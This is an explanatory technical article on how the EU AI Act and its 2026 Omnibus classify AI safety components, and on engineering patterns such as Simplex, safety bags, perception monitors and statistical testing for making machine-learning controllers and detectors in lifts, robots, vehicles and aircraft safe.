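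Medical AI software usually qualifies as high-risk under the EU AI Act, whether or not it is a safety component. A program that diagnoses strokes is itself a medical device, and devices in Class IIa or above need an independent assessment. For AI inside a larger product, the classification depends largely on what "safety component" means.

In the original text of 2024, a component qualified if it performed a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The second condition made the definition very broad. Suppose a lift contains three AI systems: one stops the doors from closing on a passenger, one predicts demand to shorten waiting times, and one controls the motor and brings the car level with each floor. Only the door system performs a safety function, but the motor controller could also injure someone if it failed and moved the lift while a passenger was stepping out.

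Lawyers and engineers can reasonably disagree about such a controller. Under the original definition, it is a safety component because its failure endangers people. But recital 55 of the same Act, on critical infrastructure such as water supply, describes safety components as systems that protect people or property and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". On that reading, a pressure alarm at a waterworks is a safety component, but the program that runs the pumps is not. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component contains a similar exclusion.

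Without the exclusion, the category would take in much of the machine, because almost every important part can hurt someone if it fails. Product law also already requires the manufacturer to make the whole machine safe. But the exclusion can leave out the AI with the most authority. Under MIL-STD-882E, a motor controller that nothing else can correct would be in the autonomous category, and if it could kill someone, it would need the most work. A door sensor with a mechanical backup would often need less.

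### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the AI Act closer to the narrower reading. According to recital 7, the old definition risked classifying more AI systems as high-risk than the danger justified. An AI system now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system does not perform a safety function if it is intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety.

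The lift's door system still qualifies, and the scheduling system now clearly does not. The motor controller's status depends on what the provider intends it to do. If its only purpose is to move the car efficiently, it counts as automation under the recital. If the provider also relies on it to keep the car from moving with the doors open, it performs a safety function, so automation is no longer its sole purpose.

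This gives developers more certainty, but it makes the classification depend on a statement by the party that would bear the duties. A provider can truthfully call a controller "automation" even if its failure could kill someone. The recital also states a broader aim, to cover AI that could adversely affect health and safety, and a court might use that aim to resist a self-serving statement of purpose. However, recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not override its articles. Whatever the legal classification, a safety engineer still needs the role description.

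The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the European Parliament gives two new dates for these duties.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
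| Safety components of products under EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new Article 6(1a), which narrows the term "safety component", also applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

The Omnibus also clarifies the condition about independent assessment. Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer assess its own product by following harmonised standards, which are European standards with a recognised legal effect. The manufacturer keeps that option when the product includes high-risk AI, so an outside body does not always examine a high-risk system.

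For many vehicles and machines, the AI Act's technical requirements are to reach developers through the rules of each sector rather than directly. Section B of Annex I covers these products, which include aircraft and road vehicles. EASA's proposed specifications are one result of this approach. Section A covers products such as lifts and medical devices, where the Act applies alongside the product law.

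The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account under seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The duty applies to AI systems that are safety components as the AI Act defines them, so a narrower definition could reduce the number of aircraft systems it covers. EASA can still ask for evidence about the other systems under ordinary aviation safety rules.

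### Machinery with self-evolving safety functions

The Omnibus also moves machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

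The Machinery Regulation already has its own rule for machine learning, which applies from 20 January 2027, like most of the regulation. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, it has to involve a notified body in the assessment. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for such assessments. If the system is built into a machine, the obligation covers only that system.

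Whether the rule applies depends on both the system's role and its technology. In a robot cell, for example, if a conventional light curtain stops the robot when someone enters, the manufacturer may carry out its own assessment of the curtain, provided that it follows suitable harmonised standards. If a self-evolving vision system does the same job, a notified body has to be involved. If the vision system only helps the robot pick up parts faster, and the light curtain still protects people, the rule does not apply to the vision system. The severity of the possible injury does not matter at this step, though it still affects the machine's risk assessment and how reliable the stop must be.

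The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that learned from data during development and then stays fixed. Read literally, the term excludes a fixed network, which no longer evolves. But the phrase "using machine learning approaches" can also describe how the behaviour came about, and the concern about opaque behaviour applies to fixed networks too. A manufacturer that plans to do its own assessment of a learned protective stop should settle this question with the authorities before it commits to a design.

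The Machinery Regulation permits learning in service within limits, whereas EASA's proposal prohibits it. The risk assessment must cover hazards from behaviour the manufacturer intends the machine to develop. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that ensures a safety function must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for one year.

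These constraints suit some roles better than others. A robot can learn a faster path between two bins inside a fixed fence, and a separate limit on its movement will still apply whatever it learns. A limit on movement gives much less protection when a vision system is learning to recognise people. The robot can stay within its permitted space and still hit someone there because the latest version of the network is worse at detecting a person in dark clothing.

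Notified bodies will have to assess such systems for up to a year and a half before the new AI requirements apply. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, authorities will presume that a system meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such AI if its manufacturer follows the standards adopted under the AI Act. This is of limited use for now because those standards have been delayed, which was one of the reasons for the Omnibus.

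## Choosing measures when the system controls the machine

Most methods for letting unproven software control a machine extend the idea of a fixed limit on a robot's movement that applies no matter what the robot learns. A capable controller runs the machine nearly all the time, but a simpler component can overrule it. Engineers analyze and test the simpler component most strictly, because that work has a realistic chance of succeeding there.

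The capable controller can still be wrong, so the simple component has to detect the error in time, have a safe action available and keep working when other software fails. Engineers have to show that it meets all three requirements on the particular machine.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the best-known version, called Simplex. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have applied it to pacemakers, remote-controlled cars and avionics. It has three parts:

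- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified
- a fallback controller, which engineers have verified
- a decision module, also verified, which selects the controller in charge

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states, admissible and recoverable. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. It is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from that point on. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 50 km/h is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no brake can stop the car in time.

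The decision module therefore has to act before the machine leaves the recoverable set. Engineers commonly shrink that set by a margin calculated from the fastest possible change of state and the length of one control cycle. If the machine is outside the smaller set, the fallback takes over.

The module can also return control once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. The condition for returning control should be stricter than the condition for taking it, because otherwise the machine may switch between controllers several times a second.

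### A braking example

Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse tug towards a stationary pallet, and the fallback controller only brakes. The tug travels at speed v and can decelerate at rate b. A state is recoverable if the distance to the pallet is at least v²/(2b).

The decision module cannot wait for that boundary. Sensing, computing and applying the brakes take a total time τ, during which the advanced controller may still be accelerating at its maximum rate, a. The distance sensor may also overestimate by up to e. The module therefore has to switch when the measured distance falls to

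D = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + e

The first two terms are the distance the tug covers during the delay, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached when the delay ends. The table uses a delay of 0.5 s, braking at 2 m/s², acceleration of 1 m/s² and a sensor error of 0.3 m.

| Speed | Braking distance alone | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.0 m | 7.5 m |
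| 6 m/s | 9.0 m | 14.0 m |

If the tug were travelling at 4 m/s and the module switched 4 m from the pallet, the tug could still hit the pallet at about 3.6 m/s. At 4 m/s, the switching distance rises to more than 12 m on a wet floor that halves the braking, and to about 11.6 m on a dry floor if the obstacle is a person walking towards the tug at 1.5 m/s.

Because of the margin, the tug can never travel faster than about 2 m/s within 3 m of an obstacle in its path, even if the learned controller could do so safely. A designer who finds this too slow should try to shorten the delay or improve the brakes before reducing the margin.

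### Finding the recoverable set and keeping the fallback alive

The recoverable set for a tug moving in a straight line can be calculated with one line of algebra, but an aircraft or a robot arm has many more variables. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable set as the constraint on any safe switching rule. Some methods work out the switching conditions in advance but look only one control period ahead. Others calculate during operation whether the machine can still recover.

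Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the requirement to verify the fallback controller in advance. Their system checks proposed commands while it runs, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding with each other, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The safety proof depends on the check instead of the fallback, so the check has to finish on time and use a sufficiently accurate model of the aircraft.

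A simple fallback is easier to justify. Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll-and-pull maneuver, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The method suits the task because the ground doesn't move and pulling up takes the aircraft away from it.

Even a perfect switching rule protects the machine only while it is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the advanced controller, the fallback and the decision module share an operating system and it crashes, the machine loses its protection. A later version, System-Level Simplex, puts the fallback and the decision module on a separate chip.

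### Safety bags

A safety bag is any arrangement around an AI system that prevents its failures from putting the equipment in a hazardous state. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), Winther and Fredriksen distinguish between checking the AI's commands and checking the state of the equipment. A command check rejects any command its rules do not allow, including commands better than a conventional controller's. A state check gives the AI more freedom because it intervenes only when the equipment approaches a limit, but that leaves less time to intervene.

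Winther and Fredriksen compare two upgrades of an existing plant. In one, the plant already has an independent safety function, such as a reactor shutdown. The AI takes over routine control, and a monitor can return control to the old software when the AI performs badly. They treat this monitor as a reliability measure, because the shutdown still keeps the plant safe. Engineers need only show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the shutdown.

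As with the hydrogen shutdown, if engineers chose the shutdown's SIL based on the old controller's performance, safety also depends on the monitor keeping demands on the shutdown no more frequent than they were under that controller.

The same condition helps decide whether the AI should keep learning in service. Winther and Fredriksen would allow it, since their safety argument treats the AI as a black box, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 would place this AI at usage level C, where learning has to stop before operation. Winther and Fredriksen's position is reasonable if the shutdown can handle the highest demand rate the AI could cause. If engineers have relied on a measured rate, the restriction makes more sense, because further learning can change that rate.

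In the other upgrade, the plant has no separate safety function, so the monitor and the old controller have to provide the safety themselves. Engineers then need evidence for these claims:

1. The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds and transfers control before the state becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from the point at which it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

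The second claim is easy to overlook because the old controller may have run the plant well for twenty years without ever starting from a state close to an emergency. Whether the design works depends largely on how fast the plant changes. A large tank that warms over several minutes leaves time to switch controllers, but an unstable drone may not.

### The patterns in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 describes three architectures for AI in safety-related systems. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) summarises them from the draft, and Standards Australia's contents list for the final report includes sections on the same subjects.

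In one pattern, which resembles the Simplex architecture, a backup without AI takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup may simply do nothing, if that is safe.

Another measure restricts the AI to a safe range of actions. Engineers can fix the range in advance, for instance by gearing the tug so that it cannot exceed 1 m/s. This is a very strong measure because it needs no perception or decision-making. But it only works for actions that are safe in every situation. A steering angle that is harmless at walking pace can overturn a vehicle at 60 km/h, so a useful steering limit has to depend on speed, which means a faulty speed sensor can make it fail.

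The remaining pattern, for cases where engineers know of neither a backup nor a safe range, uses a voter to combine the outputs of several learned components. Networks trained on the same images may fail on the same inputs, so the protection voting adds depends on how often they err together.

Combining the networks' outputs can also create a hazard. If one network steers left around a pallet and another steers right, their average drives the tug straight into it. A voter should therefore choose one complete plan that it has checked, or stop the tug.

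The patterns can be combined. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows an adapted design in which the AI's output passes through voting and limiting logic, while a supervisory component can restrict it further or switch to a backup. Combining patterns covers more kinds of failure, but every added component needs its own analysis. For most machines, it is sensible to look for a fixed limit first, then a verified fallback, and to rely on voting between networks only when neither is available.

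### Splitting an ASIL between a doer and a checker

Road-vehicle engineers often call the capable component the doer and the simple one the checker. ISO 26262 lets them divide a safety requirement between the two, which is called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. If the levels are numbered from 0 for QM to 4 for D, the two parts of every permitted split add up to the original level.

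The split is valid only if each element could meet the safety requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Two copies of one network rated B do not together meet level D, because a mistake in training affects both. The target for random hardware failures stays at the original level, so decomposition reduces development work but does not permit less reliable electronics.

For a learned steering function with an ASIL D requirement, an attractive option is to split it into a doer developed to QM and a checker developed to ASIL D. The checker must then be able to prevent the accident whatever the doer commands. It can't do this if it checks the planned path against lane markings reported by the doer. Just disconnecting the doer is also not enough on a motorway, because someone or something still has to steer.

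The table summarises the independence each design needs.

| Design | Component that carries the safety burden | What must be independent of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Fallback and decision module | Their computer, their sensor data and their access to the actuators |
| Safety bag around an already protected plant | Existing safety function | The whole function, from sensor to actuator |
| Limited range of actions | Limiter | The limiter's position in the command path and any data it uses |
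| Voting between networks | The channels together, and the voter | The voter, and the channels' errors from one another |
| Doer and checker | Mostly or entirely the checker | The checker's information and its means of stopping or correcting the doer |

### Where the safety requirements end up in an aircraft

An architecture can remove a difficult requirement from one component only by moving it elsewhere. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) trace these requirements through several aviation patterns. The table shows the results for a function with development assurance level A, the strictest.

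| Pattern | Level for the AI | Level for the other parts | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | A | No other parts | The AI meets the whole requirement |
| Monitor only | C | Monitor: A | The aircraft can tolerate losing the function |
| Backup only | C | Backup: A | The AI detects its own failures and hands over |
| Runtime assurance | C | Monitor, switch and backup: A | The monitor detects every failure of the AI |
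| Different channels for different inputs | A | A | Each input reaches the right channel |

Runtime assurance is the aviation name for a design like Simplex. Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that it works in aircraft compelling, but are much less sure that it works around a neural network. Under current practice, developers can reduce the AI to level C only once in the whole design, and the AI must still meet level C. They must also show that the monitor detects every AI failure condition in all operating conditions, and that no AI failure can disable the monitor.

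Partitioning and isolation can probably satisfy the last condition. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can satisfy the others. Level C falls just inside EASA's initial limit for machine learning, so it is acceptable in principle, but developers still have to work out how to produce the evidence.

Small design choices can invalidate the allocation. Developers usually clean up camera images before the network receives them. If the monitor uses the same cleaned images, a mistake in the cleaning could cause errors in both, so the image-cleaning software has to meet level A as well.

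The last row comes from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Neural networks replace most of a large lookup table, which is still used for inputs where the networks perform poorly. Only one channel produces the output for any given input, so no other channel can catch a network's mistake. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the design mainly saves memory and power. Its diagram looks like that of a system with a backup, so it helps to check any such diagram for what happens when a single component gives a wrong output.

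They also examine a method that enlarges the boxes a network draws around detected objects until each box is certain to contain the whole object. The guarantee is mathematical, but it doesn't cover objects the network fails to detect, such as a missed person, because they have no box to enlarge.

Fenn and colleagues conclude that the established patterns remain valid in principle for AI but need changes in practice. The usual economic case for a monitor depends on it being much cheaper to develop than the function it checks, which may not be true for learned perception.

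### When the monitor shares the controller's perception

The tug's decision module needs the distance to the pallet. If it gets that distance from the learned controller's object detector and the detector misses the pallet, both the module and the controller treat the aisle as empty. The tug then hits the pallet even though the switching formula is correct and the brakes work. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that traditional monitors often take the perception they rely on for granted.

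The obvious remedy is a separate sensor with conventional software. Fenn and colleagues cite an objection by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's. That is probably true, but the monitor's task is often easier. The controller may have to determine whether an object is a forklift or a person and where it is going. To brake the tug, the monitor only has to detect that something is 7 m ahead, which a laser scanner can do.

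A system that only checks whether something is in the way, without identifying it, stops more often. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot reliably tell the two apart, and a car that stops for everything is hardly usable. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that lidar, radar and simple rules can provide collision avoidance without AI. This is convincing for a warehouse with marked aisles, but in city traffic the rules may stop the car so often that its owner wants to switch them off.

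### Monitors for perception

Where a conventional sensor is not enough, developers can monitor the network itself. Ferreira and colleagues sort external monitors by what they examine.

| What the monitor examines | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A second network tries to reconstruct each image and flags those it reconstructs badly | It may have learned different features from the detector |
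| Values inside the network | Software compares activation patterns with those recorded in training | The best layer and method vary between datasets |
| Output | A rule flags objects that flicker in and out between video frames | The output contains little detail, so the monitor needs other context |
| Another sensor | Software compares the detector's geometry with a lidar scan | It cannot check meaning, such as what a sign says |

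A network can also output a confidence score, but the score is often high even when the network is wrong. More careful estimates of uncertainty tend to be either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for a critical system.

The experimental evidence for monitors is mixed. In an earlier comparison, Ferreira and colleagues found that several monitoring methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the original papers. A developer should therefore test a monitor with the actual detector and operating conditions before relying on it.

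After detecting that its perception is unreliable, the machine must act without relying on it. Ferreira and colleagues find that researchers usually choose emergency braking or a handover to a human driver. Braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and a driver may need longer to respond than the situation allows.

### Out-of-distribution detection

Many perception monitors check for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning data unlike those used in training. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector for European roads to illustrate where problems come from. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data.

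Such detection is useful for finding fog, a dirty lens or a gradual change in the surroundings, and the flagged images can help developers retrain the network. But an input's familiarity does not determine whether the network's answer is safe. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but does not affect whether the robot will hit anything, so a monitor that stops the robot because of it will be a nuisance.

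Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous because nothing about the input would trigger the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard image collection, was right for about 91% of test images. Researchers assume these images come from the same distribution as the training images, so even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss the errors on the other 9%. Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data are also hard to detect, and those differences can affect safety.

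The usual performance measures may not show how a monitor would behave in a machine. One common measure is the share of invalid inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of valid ones. At that setting, a monitor checking ten valid camera images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A warehouse tug that stopped at each false alarm would stop too often to be useful.

The designer could require three suspicious images in a row. That adds 0.2 s to the delay in the tug's switching rule and raises the switching distance at 4 m/s from 7.5 m to 8.9 m. Slow detection algorithms also lengthen the delay and raise the switching distance. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

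For these reasons, an out-of-distribution detector should seldom be the only safeguard against an accident caused by a learned controller. It is better suited to triggering a milder response, such as reducing speed to give a simpler protection more time to act.

### Letting the monitor use learned information

Perception Simplex, developed by Bansal, Sha and others, applies Simplex to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm. Engineers can prove which obstacles this algorithm will detect, given their height and distance, and calculate a speed from which the car can always stop. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

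The safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also stop for a car parked safely in the next one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the layers exchange information in both directions. The safety layer can report an obstacle to the learned system and request a new plan. It checks the new plan before allowing it, and brakes if that plan is also unsafe.

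More controversially, the safety layer in turn uses the learned system's lane markings. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles further away.

Bansal and colleagues allow this only for information that is independent of the protected function, here the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither function feeds into the other. The safety layer may not use anything upstream of the detector, because one error could then affect both. It also may not use anything downstream, because that would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

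They tested the lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, running each design ten times in each scenario. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | Obstacle near the lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
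|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops, but completed Synergistic Simplex runs still took 15.1 s on average, compared with 10.5 s for the learned system alone. When an obstacle was in its own lane, the car stopped safely but could not continue.

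A test in another simulator, nuPlan, used a planner that could accept the safety layer's information. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions together in one driving system.

Twenty runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions. The proof assumes that every obstacle is stationary or moving away, that all sensors work, and that the lane markings are correct. Bansal and colleagues compare the lane-marking assumption with the usual assumption that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway.

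The new link changes more than the comparison shows. If the learned system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex still stops for the obstacle, but Synergistic Simplex may place it in the next lane and only release the throttle.

Bansal and colleagues' formulas quantify the difference. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an unsafe outcome directly, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together, the probability of an unsafe outcome is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, the probabilities are 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is true only if the two errors rarely occur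 together or lane errors seldom mislead the safety layer.

Their definition of independence does not ensure that the errors rarely coincide. Two functions can satisfy it while sharing a camera, and in the CARLA tests a single learned model produces both from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun on a wet road could easily hide the lane markings and an obstacle at once, whereas glare does not usually cause brakes to fail.

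Anyone who adopts the design should therefore update the lane detector's role description. The detector's output previously served only the learned driving system, but now it also helps decide whether the emergency brake acts. This places the detector inside the safety function, at usage level A1 in TR 5469. The developer needs evidence of how often the lane detector misplaces a boundary, especially in conditions where the obstacle detector also performs poorly.

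## Choosing measures when the system is itself the protection

A learned controller can make mistakes fairly often if a fallback or a separate shutdown catches them. On the factory vehicles without a laser scanner, nothing catches the person detector's mistakes, so reliable detection depends entirely on the neural network, the part engineers find hardest to verify.

A designer should therefore check first whether inherently safe design could make a detector in this role unnecessary. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a robot that works next to people. A permanent limit on its speed and force makes it safer but less productive, so a manufacturer may prefer to slow it only when someone is close. People's safety then depends on the device that recognises them.

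A designer can also reduce how often the detector is needed. By the formula for rare demands, PFD = h/d, if a barrier keeps nine out of ten people out of the aisle, the detector can fail on ten times as large a share of the remaining demands. Adding a barrier is probably cheaper than making a network ten times more reliable.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a detector fails on a share p of demands. The probability that it passes n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If n is large enough to make this probability 5% or less and the detector still passes every demand, engineers can be 95% confident that its true failure probability is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives

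n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Demands without a failure | Level with this upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | SIL 1 |
| 0.01 | 299 | SIL 2 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | SIL 3 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | SIL 4 |

Each row supports only the weakest performance its level allows and covers only part of what IEC 61508 requires. The standard also has requirements for the hardware and the development process, so 29 successful tests are not enough for a detector to reach SIL 1.

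The counts assume that the detector has no misses during the test. A test plan that allows one miss needs 473 demands instead of 299. A detector also has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 0.5% of people, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a miss. For a 90% chance, it must miss no more than about 0.035%.

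If people cross the vehicle's path all day, the relevant measure is dangerous failures per hour. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for SIL 1, takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of constant use for one vehicle. A hundred vehicles could accumulate those hours in about four months, but they would need more than three years for SIL 2.

One way to collect this evidence without exposing people to an unprotected vehicle is to leave the laser scanner in place as protection during a trial and count the people it detects but the network misses. The count leaves out anyone both of them miss.

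Keeping a second sensor permanently would reduce the testing needed. If two sensors each miss at most 3% of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person at most 0.09% of the time. Showing that a sensor misses at most 3% of people takes 99 demands, compared with 2,995 to show that a single sensor misses at most 0.1%. But 99 demands are too few to show that the misses are independent, so engineers need other evidence, such as different sensing principles and separate power supplies.

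### What counts as one demand

Images from one video are not independent demands. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 300 while a vehicle spends ten seconds approaching a crouching worker. Depending on whether the network recognises the posture, it will probably either find the worker in nearly all 300 images or miss the worker in nearly all of them. The recording is therefore much closer to one demand than to 300, and a team that counted each image as a demand could claim to have met the SIL 2 limit after a single encounter.

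Even a hundred separate recordings of approaches to one volunteer, wearing the same jacket under the same lamp, are weak evidence of how the detector will perform with other people.

The demands also have to be representative of the place where the detector will work. Suppose it misses 0.2% of people who are standing and 20% of people who are crouching. In a warehouse where one person in a hundred crouches, it misses about 0.4% overall, which is within the SIL 2 band. In a repair shop where one in ten crouches, the same detector misses about 2.2%, which is only good enough for SIL 1, so the warehouse result does not apply there. Winter clothing, new lighting or a different camera height could also invalidate a test result.

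### From an aircraft's safety target to a neural network's

A detector often combines several images before it decides, so the target for the whole function must be converted into a target for each image. Pai (2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches camera images for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. The system can alert the pilots or brake by itself, but the calculation covers only the alert.

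The safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier study of the system used a fault tree to divide this allowance among the possible causes and assigned 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two of these signs on an average flight, so the detector's limit is half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The available time limits how many images the system can use. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 m during the pilots' three-second reaction time and needs another 20 m to brake. If detection starts 85 m from the sign, that leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds. The system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, which need not be consecutive.

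It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, so the network's true error must not exceed 12.4%. For testing, Pai sets a stricter limit of 10%, at which P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

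The miss rate in a test can differ from the true rate by chance. Pai allows a difference of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 0.1% chance that the real difference is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that does not depend on how the data are distributed, then requires at least 26,393 independent samples. Pai calls this figure pessimistic and expects that other statistical methods could reduce it.

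The formula permits a network with a safety function to miss one image in ten because the network has 12 chances to recognise each sign, and the formula treats those chances as independent. If they were independent, making the system-level limit two thousand times stricter, at 10⁻⁷, would lower the permitted error per image only from 12.4% to about 4%.

But suppose 1% of signs are so dirty that the network misses them in every image, and it misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. The network still meets the 10% requirement on average, yet the system misses at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit.

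Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated. He defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements, but says that engineers must not use the assumption to verify that those requirements are met. That is reasonable if they also test the limit on missing a whole sign. This takes 14,978 independent encounters without a miss by the zero-failure formula, each with its own sequence of images. Testing the average error per image would not reveal the problem with dirty signs.

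The aircraft example is also easier than the factory vehicle without a scanner, because the pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves and the alert is an extra protection in case they are distracted. If the system replaced the pilots, a missed sign could have much worse effects and the limit would be stricter.

### Why the SIL tables do not carry over

IEC 61508 has tables that list measures for conventional software for each development step and SIL. Similar tables for machine learning would save developers a lot of argument, but Adler and Klaes, who developed their case in the German research project ExamAI, think such tables would be hard to justify.

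Part of the problem is that engineers develop neural networks in different steps from ordinary software and use different methods to avoid and find faults. New tables could cover these steps, but the measures for a given SIL should be as effective for a network as the existing ones are for ordinary software. The standards do not specify how effective the existing measures are, so there is no benchmark for the new ones.

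Adler and Klaes argue that the numerical targets do not provide that benchmark, because they apply to random hardware faults, whereas the standards treat every software fault as systematic. They also consider the higher targets out of reach. A SIL 4 function that is rarely called on must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands, while networks for common classification tasks typically misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures.

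The lack of a benchmark is the stronger part of the argument. The numerical comparison is less conclusive because errors are counted per input and failures per demand, and a detector may examine many inputs during one demand. The range given for networks also overlaps with the bands for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The argument therefore does not rule out learned protection with modest targets.

Instead of tables, Adler and Klaes propose an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to evidence and states its assumptions. For an infrared person detector, one assumption would be that a worker's body heat is visible through clothing, which might lead the operator to restrict what workers wear. The case for a neural network would first have to show that:

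- conventional software could not reasonably do the job
- other parts of the design limit the consequences of its errors as far as reasonably practicable

Developers would have to show that they have reduced the probability of dangerous errors as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a target. After the machine enters service, measurements are used to check whether the claims and assumptions hold.

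This approach suits a detector with no backup because a reviewer can see which assumptions people's safety depends on. However, experts at an ExamAI workshop pointed out that two auditors may judge the same case differently, that few people know both safety engineering and data science, and that suppliers may not want to reveal how their products work. A checklist can be quicker and cheaper, even if it does not fit the technology as well.

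### Proposals since 2022

ISO/IEC TR 5469 did not supply the missing tables, but other proposals help developers with parts of the safety argument.

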